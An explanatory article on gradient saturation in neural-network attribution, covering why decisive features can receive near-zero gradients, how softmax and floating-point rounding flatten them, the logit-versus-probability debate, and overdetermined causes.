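# Gradient saturation: why features that decide a model's output can get a zero gradient

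## What does it mean for a gradient to saturate?

Gradient saturation occurs when a trained machine-learning model's output has levelled off, so that small changes to the input barely affect it and its gradient is close to zero. This matters because many tools for explaining a model's output rank the parts of the input by gradient. Suppose an image classifier has recognised a dog from the pixels of its head, and its confidence is already near its maximum. Slightly brightening one of those pixels barely changes the confidence, so the gradient for that pixel is near zero. Anyone who takes a small gradient to mean a small role will wrongly conclude that the head contributed little to the answer.

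### Gradients, saliency maps and baselines

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, the features x₁, …, xₙ, and returns one or more scores. In an image classifier, the features are pixel intensities and each class has a score. In a language model, the features are the numbers that encode the text so far, and each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) has a score. Training sets the function's constants, called weights. These stay fixed afterward, and an analyst can differentiate f like any other function.

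To explain a prediction, the analyst picks one output f and computes its input gradient, the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ at the actual input. Entry i is the rate at which the output would change if feature i alone moved slightly. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single pass by applying the chain rule from the output back to the features, so the gradient takes very little compute.

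The practice of using gradients to measure feature importance comes from linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the gradient is the list of coefficients w at every input, and feature i adds exactly wᵢxᵢ to the score. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defining the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability. They tested it on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had positive gradients, so the method can recover real knowledge.

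*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the same idea to deep image classifiers. Its saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels) and displays the results as an image. The method is justified by a first-order approximation, in which the score at an image z near the input x is about f(x) plus the sum of ∂f/∂xᵢ · (zᵢ − xᵢ). This formula holds at any distance for a linear model, but only close to x for a deep network. Under saturation, the network's behaviour close to x is a very poor guide to its behaviour further away.

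A derivative measures how fast the output changes with a feature, but an analyst often wants an attribution, which is a score for how much of the output to credit to each feature. The simplest recipe, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, or more generally by the difference between that value and its value in a baseline. The baseline, which some authors call the reference, is the input that stands for "feature absent". An all-black image is a common choice for photographs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses all zeros for handwritten digits, because the background of those images is zero, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. The paper suggests choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Many implementations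 multiply by the feature value alone, which amounts to using a baseline of zero.

A logit is the raw score S for a class or token, and it has no upper limit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, z), which networks apply to intermediate values. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. An analyst can differentiate a logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did, or a probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did, and the two may level off at different inputs.

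### A worked example

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Take the baseline to be x = 0 and the actual input to be x = 2.

| x | 1 − x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | slope of f | gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 to the left, 0 to the right | 1 or 0 |
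| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and since x is the only feature, the whole rise is due to x. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input is 0 × 2 = 0. The second column shows why. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1. Increasing x to 2.01 changes that to −1.01, and the ReLU returns 0 either way. The output changes only if x falls by more than 1, but a derivative only describes arbitrarily small steps.

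The failure is also abrupt. At x = 0.5, gradient × input gives 0.5, the correct credit. It stays correct up to x = 1, where the output reaches its maximum, and then drops to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require every attribution method to give a feature a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. They use this example to show that gradients break that requirement.

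Real networks usually level off smoothly, and then the gradient is tiny without being exactly zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Between the baseline and the input, the output rises by about 0.993. The slope at the input is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034. Since x = 1, gradient × input also attributes about 0.034 to the feature, which is only about 3% of the rise it produced.

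### What a zero derivative does and does not establish

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three statements about a feature, the weakest of which is that the partial derivative at the input is zero. The strongest is that f does not depend on the feature anywhere, and the middle one is that f does not depend on it in some neighbourhood of the input. For reasonably smooth functions, each statement implies the weaker ones, but no statement implies a stronger one. In the ReLU example, the two weaker statements hold at x = 2 because f is constant for every x above 1, but the strongest is false because f varies below 1.

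A gradient can be zero at a single point or across a whole neighbourhood, and only the second case is saturation in the strict sense. Baehrens and colleagues illustrated the first case with three clusters of data in a row, with the middle cluster in its own class. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the cluster, so the derivative there is zero, but moving left or right lowers the probability. The second derivatives still identify the horizontal direction as the one that matters. In a flat region the second derivatives are zero as well, and Baehrens and colleagues conceded that their approach gives no meaningful explanation there.

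Raskutti and colleagues also show this in practice with a small, already trained classifier of handwritten digits. They computed attributions for the five images of the digit 0 to which the model gave the highest probability of being a 0, and for the five to which it gave the lowest. For the confident, correct predictions, the saliency maps and the gradient × input maps were both practically blank. Ten images of one digit are too few to show how common the problem is, but here it affected the predictions that the model was surest of.

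### Saturated units, saturated outputs and vanishing gradients

Researchers use "saturated" to describe both units inside a network and the network's output. A unit is saturated when its response has levelled off, as a ReLU's has when its input is negative, and an output is saturated when the final score has levelled off. A saturated unit need not flatten the output, because the features may still affect the output through other paths. Suppose we add a direct connection to the example above, so that f(x) = x + 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU is still flat, but the output has slope 1. Gradient × input still underestimates the feature's contribution, accounting for only 2 of the output's increase of 3 from the baseline.

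A network's output can also be flat when none of its units is. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) agrees with the original example for every x ≥ 0. At x = 2, both of its ReLUs are active, but their slopes cancel, so the output is flat. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) also makes this distinction, stating that the whole network can saturate, not only its individual neurons.

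Vanishing gradients during training are a different, older problem. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Here the gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and when it is close to zero the network stops learning. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tracked this in networks built from sigmoids, S-shaped functions that are flat at both ends. In a network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell to 0, where the sigmoid is flat. Little gradient reached the layers below, and learning slowed until the top layer began to recover around the hundredth pass through the data. A network with five hidden layers never recovered.

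Glorot and Bengio also found that training gradients can shrink without saturation. The variance of the gradient falls to a third at each layer going back through the network when units are still in their nearly linear range and the starting weights are random in the way that was usual at the time, but better starting weights fix this.

Gradient saturation is related to the vanishing gradients that slow training, since backpropagation computes the gradients for both inputs and weights, and a flat unit blocks both. But a small input gradient in a trained network doesn't make the network work any less well, though it can mislead people who read the gradient as an explanation. The term "vanishing gradients" is sometimes used for both problems. Raskutti and colleagues, for example, used it to explain their blank digit maps, though their classifier had finished training.

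### Early descriptions, and the case of the well-trained network

The remark by Baehrens and colleagues in 2009 seems to be among the earliest acknowledgments that a gradient explanation can give no information. They treated this as a limitation that matters little for classifiers whose probabilities are seldom completely flat. The problem became clear for deep networks in 2016, when *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a ReLU has zero gradient when it is off, even though its being off can carry information. In the paper's example, moving two inputs from 0 to −1 switches off a ReLU and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. Both inputs then have zero gradient, although only they could have caused the fall. The paper noted the same problem in recurrent networks, where the sigmoid and tanh gates have slopes close to zero at the high and low settings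 that can matter most.

Later that year Sundararajan and colleagues examined how common saturation is in working networks. They gave an accurate image classifier photographs that they gradually brightened from black to normal. The score of the winning class typically levelled off long before the photograph reached full brightness.

That result seems odd given the work on training. If saturation stops a network from learning, a network that has learned well should be free of it. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection themselves and hypothesized that the gradients of important features are not saturated early in training, and flatten only after the network has learned those features adequately, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. Their measurements come from finished networks, so they don't test this hypothesis directly. A direct test would track the input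 gradients of the same examples throughout training.

A simple argument makes the hypothesis at least plausible. Suppose the correct output is 1 for every x between 1 and 2. A function that gets this right has an average slope of zero over that range, because it starts and ends at the same value. So if an output has a ceiling, as a probability does, it must be nearly flat across any range of inputs where it is confidently right. Glorot and Bengio's records are consistent with this for individual units. At the end of training, many tanh units in the lower layers of their networks had outputs near −1 or 1, where the function is nearly flat, and those networks had learned their task. So although early saturation can stop a network from learning, saturation in the finished model may be a by-product of learning.

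## Which parts of a network flatten the output, and does reading the logit avoid it?

Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of the operations between a feature and the output, so one slope near zero can shrink the whole product. The usual way to avoid saturation is to differentiate the logit, which leaves out the final softmax. This removes only one of the many operations that can be flat, because most of them are inside the network. It also makes the gradient depend on a part of the logits that doesn't affect the model's answer.

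### The slopes of common activation functions

Between its layers of weighted sums, a network passes each intermediate value z through an activation function. Here are six common ones, with their slopes at four values of z. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Function | Formula | Slope at −5 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 5 | Slope at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 |
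| Tanh | 2σ(2z) − 1 | 0.00018 | 1 | 0.00018 | 0.000000008 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU6 | min(max(0, z), 6) | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.000007 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | −0.027 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is at most 0.25. At z = 5 the sigmoid returns 0.993 and its slope is about 1/40 of the maximum. At z = 10 it returns 0.99995 and its slope is less than 1/5,000 of the maximum. The slope shrinks in the same way for negative z, so a sigmoid passes back almost no gradient when its output is close to 0 or 1.

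A ReLU is exactly flat for every negative z, so a feature that switches a unit off gets no gradient through that unit. In the 2016 example, two inputs turned off a ReLU and both got a zero gradient, although nothing else could have caused the output to fall.

ReLU6 caps ReLU at 6, so it is flat above 6 as well as below 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example of a capped network in which a hidden unit doubles the input, y = 2x, and the output is y capped at 1. (The paper prints the cap as max(y, 1), but the example needs min(y, 1).) At x = 1, y is 2 and the output is 1. The slope of the output with respect to y is zero there, so the gradient multiplied by the unit's value is also zero, even though the output depends on x only through y.

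Max-pooling, which many image networks use to shrink their layers, keeps the largest value in each small block of neighbouring units. The pooled value has slope 1 with respect to the largest value and is flat, with slope 0, only with respect to the others. If a block contains 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.10, the 0.90 gets the entire gradient, even though removing it would only lower the pooled value to 0.89.

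Taking a minimum has the same effect, and a network can do this with a ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to show that the larger input always gets a zero gradient, even though the minimum is high only if both inputs are high. With a = 3 and b = 5, the ReLU is off, so small changes in b don't affect the output. With a = 5 and b = 3, the ReLU is on, and a affects the output through two paths, whose slopes of 1 and −1 cancel.

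Many language models use GELU or SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU. The ReLU's slope is exactly zero for negative inputs, while theirs approach zero gradually, SiLU's much more slowly than GELU's. At z = −10, SiLU's slope is still about −0.0004, while GELU's is around −10⁻²¹. These slopes are negative because both functions dip slightly below zero for moderately negative z, then climb back towards zero as z falls further. A negative slope can give a feature's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose a feature pushes the input of a SiLU from 2 down to −5, which lowers the unit's value from 1.76 to −0.03. Multiplying the slope at −5, about −0.027, by the change of −7 gives a small positive contribution, where a ReLU would give zero.

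### What one flat unit does to the features behind it

By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is a sum over all the routes from that feature to the output, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. Take three features that reach the output through a single sigmoid:

u = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃, f = 10σ(u)

At the input (2, 2, 1), u is 10 and σ(u) has slope 0.000045. Each partial derivative is 10 × 0.000045 times the feature's weight, which gives about 0.00045, 0.0009 and 0.0018. f rises from 5 at the all-zeros baseline to almost 10 at this input, but the gradient × input values add up to less than 0.005.

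The sigmoid multiplied all three gradients by the same small number, so the features still rank in the same order, and x₃ still has four times the gradient of x₁, as its weight would suggest. If a ReLU that is off replaced the sigmoid, all three gradients would be exactly zero and could no longer be used to rank the features.

Adding 0.5x₁ to the output gives x₁ a second route and raises its gradient to about 0.5. Gradient × input becomes 1.0 for x₁ and 0.002 for each of the others, so x₁ gets more than 99% of the total attribution. But the sigmoid still produced 5 of the output's total rise of 6, and x₂ and x₃ supplied 8 units of the 10-unit increase in the sigmoid's input. Saturation therefore distorts a ranking most when only some features can bypass the flat unit.

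Many networks are designed with such paths around flat parts. In a residual network, each layer adds its result, g(h), to its input, h, so the layer's slope is 1 + g′(h). Where g is flat, the slope is still 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect what g contributed to the output.

### How the softmax flattens a probability

The softmax can be analysed in the same way. Let p be the probability of class c, let A = exp(z_c), where z_c is that class's logit, and let B be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Then p = A/(A + B). Raising z_c changes A at the rate A and leaves B alone, so the quotient rule gives

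∂p/∂z_c = [A(A + B) − A · A]/(A + B)² = AB/(A + B)² = p(1 − p).

The log probability is log p = z_c − log(A + B), so its slope is 1 − A/(A + B) = 1 − p. The table also lists the logit margin, z_c − log B, which measures how far the class's logit exceeds the other classes' logits, combined as log B. The probability is the sigmoid of this margin, so the probability's slope has the sigmoid's form, p(1 − p).

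| Probability p | Logit margin | Slope of p | Slope of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Taking the logarithm helps with classes to which the model assigns a low probability p, because log p still has a slope where p is flat. It doesn't help with confident predictions, because both slopes shrink towards zero as p approaches 1.

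The other logits matter as well, because raising a rival's logit lowers p. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the full gradient with respect to the input. Write ∇z_c for the input gradient of the logit, and R for the average of the rivals' logit gradients, weighted by how much of the remaining probability each rival holds. Their result then takes the form

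∇p = p(1 − p)(∇z_c − R) and ∇log p = (1 − p)(∇z_c − R).

The same relation holds for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to draw a coarse heatmap. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM map of a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and the logit map of each rival class. The subtraction removes regions that a rival's map also highlights.

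At any one input, ∇p and ∇log p differ only in scale. Both are proportional to ∇z_c − R, the gradient of the logit margin, which contains no shrinking factor. This probably explains why Grad-CAM maps of the probability and of its logarithm were barely distinguishable in a trial by Lerma and Lucas on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Rescaling each map to full brightness before displaying it completely undoes the softmax's flattening, unless the numbers have rounded to zero.

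The shrinking factor distorts results that depend on the size of the gradient. If an analyst averages gradients over a thousand images, the images with the most confident predictions hardly count. Adding gradients along a path from a baseline causes the same problem, because p changes from step to step and each step gets a different weight. In Lerma and Lucas's trial, a path-based version of Grad-CAM produced visibly different maps for p and log p.

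### When a small slope rounds to exactly zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they cannot represent very small differences near 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, describe how this affects the softmax. Standard code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit so that the exponentials don't overflow. The top class then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, and the other classes together contribute e^(−m), where m is the logit margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computed probability p is then exactly 1, and the computed slope, 1 − p, is exactly 0.

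The margin at which this happens depends on the number format. It is about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic but only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format widely used for neural networks. A margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.996, so if the softmax is computed in bf16, the top logit's gradient becomes zero on predictions that are confident but not unusual. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability has to be within about 0.00000006 of 1 for this to happen.

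Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) had already named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They give 2⁻²³ as the smallest number that changes a 32-bit 1 when added to it. The margin of 16.6 corresponds to half of that, because computers round to the nearest value. The paper explains that a network can reach such margins because, once it classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up every logit by the same factor lowers the loss further without changing any prediction. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic without regularization, the training updates aligned with the direction that scales up the logits, and the logits grew until the gradients rounded to zero.

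Rounding removes the input gradient in stages. Barron and colleagues point out that the gradients with respect to the other logits survive until the margin reaches about 88. Between 16.6 and 88, the computed input gradient of log p therefore lacks the term for the predicted class but keeps the terms for its rivals. The resulting map is both faint and incorrect, so rescaling its brightness does not fix it. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, standard libraries return zero for the log-probability of the first class and for the gradient with respect to its logit. The correct gradient is about 0.00000003. Barron and colleagues avoid the error by never adding e^(−m) to 1. They consider margins as extreme as those in their experiments uncommon in standard large-scale training.

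Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted exact zeros in the gradients of a trained classifier of small photographs. They were studying adversarial attacks, which change an image very slightly to make a classifier err. A standard attack follows the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct class. For the test images that the model classified correctly, almost every entry of that gradient was exactly zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective, although it doesn't change any classification. Given the figures from Barron and colleagues, zeros in almost every entry suggest that this model's margins were close to 88 or higher, well above 16.6.

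The model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly without an attack. The attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered that only to 78.9%, which made the model look robust. When Croce and Hein ran the same kind of attack on the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, accuracy fell to about 40%, because the softmax and the rounding had hidden gradient information that was still available from the logits. They chose this model to illustrate the failure, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs.

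### The case for differentiating the logit

Reading the logit instead of the softmax output removes the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient, and the rounding error with it. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this and show the problem with using the final output. In their example, the output is a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂. Both features are zero at the baseline, which gives an output of 0.5. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost exactly 1. DeepLIFT, the method they introduce, divides the change in the output among the features, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. With both features at 100, the output is again almost 1 and each feature gets 0.25, so the score of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled.

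At the logit, DeepLIFT gives 50 and 0 for the first input and 100 and 100 for the second. These scores follow the features' values and can be compared across inputs. Plain gradients do even worse than DeepLIFT at the sigmoid's output, where they are about 10⁻²² for the first input and 10⁻⁸⁷ for the second. At the logit, the gradient is 1 for both features on both inputs.

Sarpong and Commey still follow this convention in their 2026 survey, treating the logit as the output to explain in a model with several classes. Experiments also give it some support. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that explaining logits helps gradient methods and path methods locate the relevant region of an image, although methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities.

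### The case against

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a function g(x) is added to every logit, each exponential is multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels between numerator and denominator. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this leaves the probabilities, the loss and their gradients unchanged but changes the gradient of every logit by ∇g, and g can be any function. For example, suppose a two-class model has logits 2x₁ and 0, and 100x₂ is added to both. Judged by the gradient of the first logit, x₂ now looks fifty times as important as x₁, although it has no effect on either probability.

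In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19 by summing the activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplying it by 10, and adding the result to every logit. Because this shifts every logit equally, the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. But its Grad-CAM maps computed from logits highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

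A shared term as blatant as that one only appears when someone tampers with the network, but a milder version could arise in ordinary training. The loss compares probabilities with the correct answers, so shifting all logits equally doesn't change it, and training on that loss alone doesn't push the network to remove such a shift. Two training runs could therefore end with the same probabilities but different logit gradients.

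Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether logit gradients in ordinary networks reflect something other than classification. They proposed that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. They trained some image classifiers with an extra term that improved this measure and others with a term that made it worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the image's mean pixel value and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the first group identified unimportant pixels better than those of an ordinary network, and gradients from the second group did worst. Yet the ordinary network was the most accurate classifier, at 78.0%, against 72.2% for the first group and 74.9% for the second.

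In a further test, gradients from the first group were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying the pixels that network did not need. This casts some doubt on the view that a logit's gradient describes the model it comes from. But the extra training also changed the networks in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from a shared term.

Probabilities also have a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that when a prediction is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a little noise can obscure them. Lerma and Lucas generally argue for probabilities, especially for methods that add up gradients along a path. Their reason is that training adjusts the probabilities. But they think logits may work better for methods that rely on the gradient at a single input, such as Grad-CAM.

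### Outputs that avoid both problems

An analyst can avoid both the flat probability and the arbitrary logit by using a difference between logits, which cancels the shared term without passing through the softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting the mean over all classes from each feature's contribution to a logit. Another option is to subtract the logit of one chosen rival, as the attack by Croce and Hein did. The logit margin also cancels the shared term, and its gradient is ∇z_c − R, which is the probability's gradient without the factor that shrinks it.

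| Output to differentiate | Its gradient | Softmax flattens it when p is near 1 | A shared term changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p)(∇z_c − R) | yes | no |
| Log-probability | (1 − p)(∇z_c − R) | yes | no |
| Logit | ∇z_c | no | yes |
| Logit minus the class mean | ∇z_c minus the mean logit gradient | no | no |
| Difference from one rival's logit | ∇z_c minus the rival's gradient | no | no |
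| Logit margin | ∇z_c − R | no | no |

The last three measure different things. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes has to decide between two breeds of dog. Subtracting the class mean compares the chosen breed with all the other classes, including teapots and trucks, so fur and ears will score highly. Subtracting the other breed's logit cancels whatever the two breeds have in common and leaves the markings that separate them. The margin weights each rival by its probability, so here it would come close to the comparison between breeds. It is the natural choice for someone who wanted to explain the probability. The program should compute the margin directly from the logits, because log(p/(1 − p)) fails once p has rounded to 1.

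All these gradients depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles the gradients, even though the model still picks the same class for every input. For their attack, Croce and Hein therefore also tried dividing the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which makes the result independent of scale.

### Why the logit can be flat too

A logit has no upper limit in its formula, but it is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, which may have levelled off. If f in the example with three features and one sigmoid were a logit, it could still never exceed 10, and its gradients at the input (2, 2, 1) would be as tiny as before. Using a logit difference or a margin would not help, because the gradient of anything computed from that sigmoid contains the same small factor.

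Logits flatten in real networks too. When Sundararajan and colleagues brightened photographs step by step from black, the winning class's logit and probability both levelled off, as did the activity of the layers in between. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) also reports long flat stretches in the logits of image classifiers, and describes the softmax as a further source of saturation. Language models also use a softmax inside the network, to set how much each word draws on others. It follows the same formula, so it flattens too.

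An analyst can check for this kind of flatness by running the model on the baseline and comparing the change in the logit with the sum of gradient × input over all features. In the three-feature example, the logit changes by 5, but the sum is below 0.005. Other kinds of curvature can also make the two disagree, but when the logit changes a lot and the sum is close to zero, a flat unit somewhere below the softmax is a likely cause.

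## Is a zero gradient a mistake when the feature decided the output?

A zero gradient is the correct value of the derivative, and it means that a slight change to the feature would have essentially no effect on the output. It is a mistake to use it as a measure of how much the feature contributed. When two features are each enough to produce the output, their individual contributions are hard to measure, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

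### Two questions about one feature

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a higher score for a higher income, up to $60,000, and ignores any income above that. For an applicant who earns $100,000, the gradient for income is zero because another $1,000 would not raise the score. But income still helped this applicant, whose score would be much lower with no income at all.

A defender of gradients can say that they answer the first question exactly, without requiring a choice of baseline, and that readers are wrong to treat them as an answer to the second. The first question also matters in practice. An adversarial attack like Croce and Hein's is allowed to change an image only slightly, so the attacker needs to know what slight changes do.

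Critics reply that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know what produced the output. Shrikumar and colleagues see it as a limitation that gradients describe how the output behaves only at the actual input, not over a range of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

### What the Sensitivity(a) axiom assumes

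Sundararajan and colleagues turned this comparison into an axiom, Sensitivity(a), which is the requirement that gradients break in the one-ReLU example at x = 2. If an input and its baseline differ only in feature i and their outputs differ, the attribution of feature i must not be zero. (A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a zero for any feature on which f does not depend at all.)

The axiom assumes that an attribution compares two inputs, while a gradient is computed at only one. A defender of gradients can therefore accept that they fail the axiom and still hold that they correctly measure how the output responds to small changes in that input.

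Whether a zero score is a mistake also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of x = 1.5 in the same example, the output is 1 at both points, so the axiom does not require a nonzero score, and zero is right. Sundararajan and colleagues think that most networks have a natural neutral baseline, but the choice can matter a great deal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Replacing the neurons' values with a baseline of zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Using their values from other capital-city questions as the baseline made almost no difference, because those values were nearly the same for every question.

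Sensitivity(a) is also a weak requirement, since any non-zero score satisfies it. In the smooth example from Sarpong and Commey, gradient × input credits the feature with only about 3% of the rise it produced, which is still enough to pass. Completeness is stricter because the attributions must add up to the whole change in the output. If only one feature differs from the baseline and the unchanged features get no credit, the changed feature must get credit for the whole change.

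### Two features that are each enough

Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network in which the problem goes beyond gradients:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

| i₁ | i₂ | Input to the ReLU | y | Slope of y for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 below, 0 above |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 below, 0 above |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Setting either i₁ or i₂ alone to 0 raises the ReLU's input from −1 to 0, but the ReLU still returns 0, so y stays at 1. Setting both to 0 brings y down to 0.

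Occlusion, a common alternative to gradients, removes one feature at a time and runs the model again. It moves the feature all the way to its baseline, so it can detect an effect even when the activation function is flat at the input. In the one-feature example, it correctly shows that removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0. But in the two-feature network, it gives both features a score of zero, just as the gradient does.

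Here the two features are redundant, and redundancy can flatten an output even when no activation function is flat. Let s = i₁ + i₂ and y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the function from earlier whose two active ReLUs cancel. It has the same output as the original network at all four inputs in the table, so removing either feature at (1, 1) still doesn't change the output. The gradient would be zero there whatever units the network used to compute this function, because when i₂ is 1, y equals 1 for every value of i₁ from 0 upward.

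A larger step is enough for a flat unit, but redundant features have to be removed together. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets to remove, which is too many to test for an image. Starting from the baseline and adding each feature on its own takes less computation. Adding either feature to (0, 0) raises y from 0 to 1, so we find both.

However, adding features one at a time fails when the output needs both of them, as in y = ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1). Adding either one to (0, 0) leaves y at 0, while removing either one from (1, 1) takes y from 1 to 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) shows that the same holds for components inside a language model. Removing components one at a time cannot find every member of a redundant set, and restoring them one at a time cannot find every member of a set that the output needs jointly, so the paper combines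 the two methods. Gradient estimates of the effect of removal do worse than actual removal, because they miss redundant components entirely. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs extreme cases in which inserting any one component is enough to produce the behaviour, but no single component is necessary for it.

None of these tests shows how to divide the credit. Sensitivity(a) doesn't apply, because (1, 1) and (0, 0) differ in two features. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, which rules out two zeros but allows 1 and 0 as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Restoring features one at a time gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. Together with completeness, that gives each feature 0.5, the same scores that DeepLIFT and integrated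 gradients give for this network.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same problem, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects their work to research on neural networks. Many methods for studying networks rely on a test that David Lewis formalised in 1973, in which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Removing one throw would not have prevented the break, so by this test the break depends on neither, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

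Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the two-feature network is an example. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. On that view, a feature may have helped cause the output even if occlusion gives it a zero.

Preemption is a related case. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's rock hits nothing. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but here only Suzy's rock was the cause.

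Overdetermination also makes it hard to choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a model in which parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. A smaller model with only A, or only B, gives the same output for every input, so an analyst cannot choose between the explanations by comparing outputs. Intervening on the parts helps, because switching off A changes the A-only model's output but not the original's.

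The comparison with rocks is limited because a bottle either breaks or doesn't, while a network's output is a number. Mueller notes that when several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstration of true overdetermination in a large language model.

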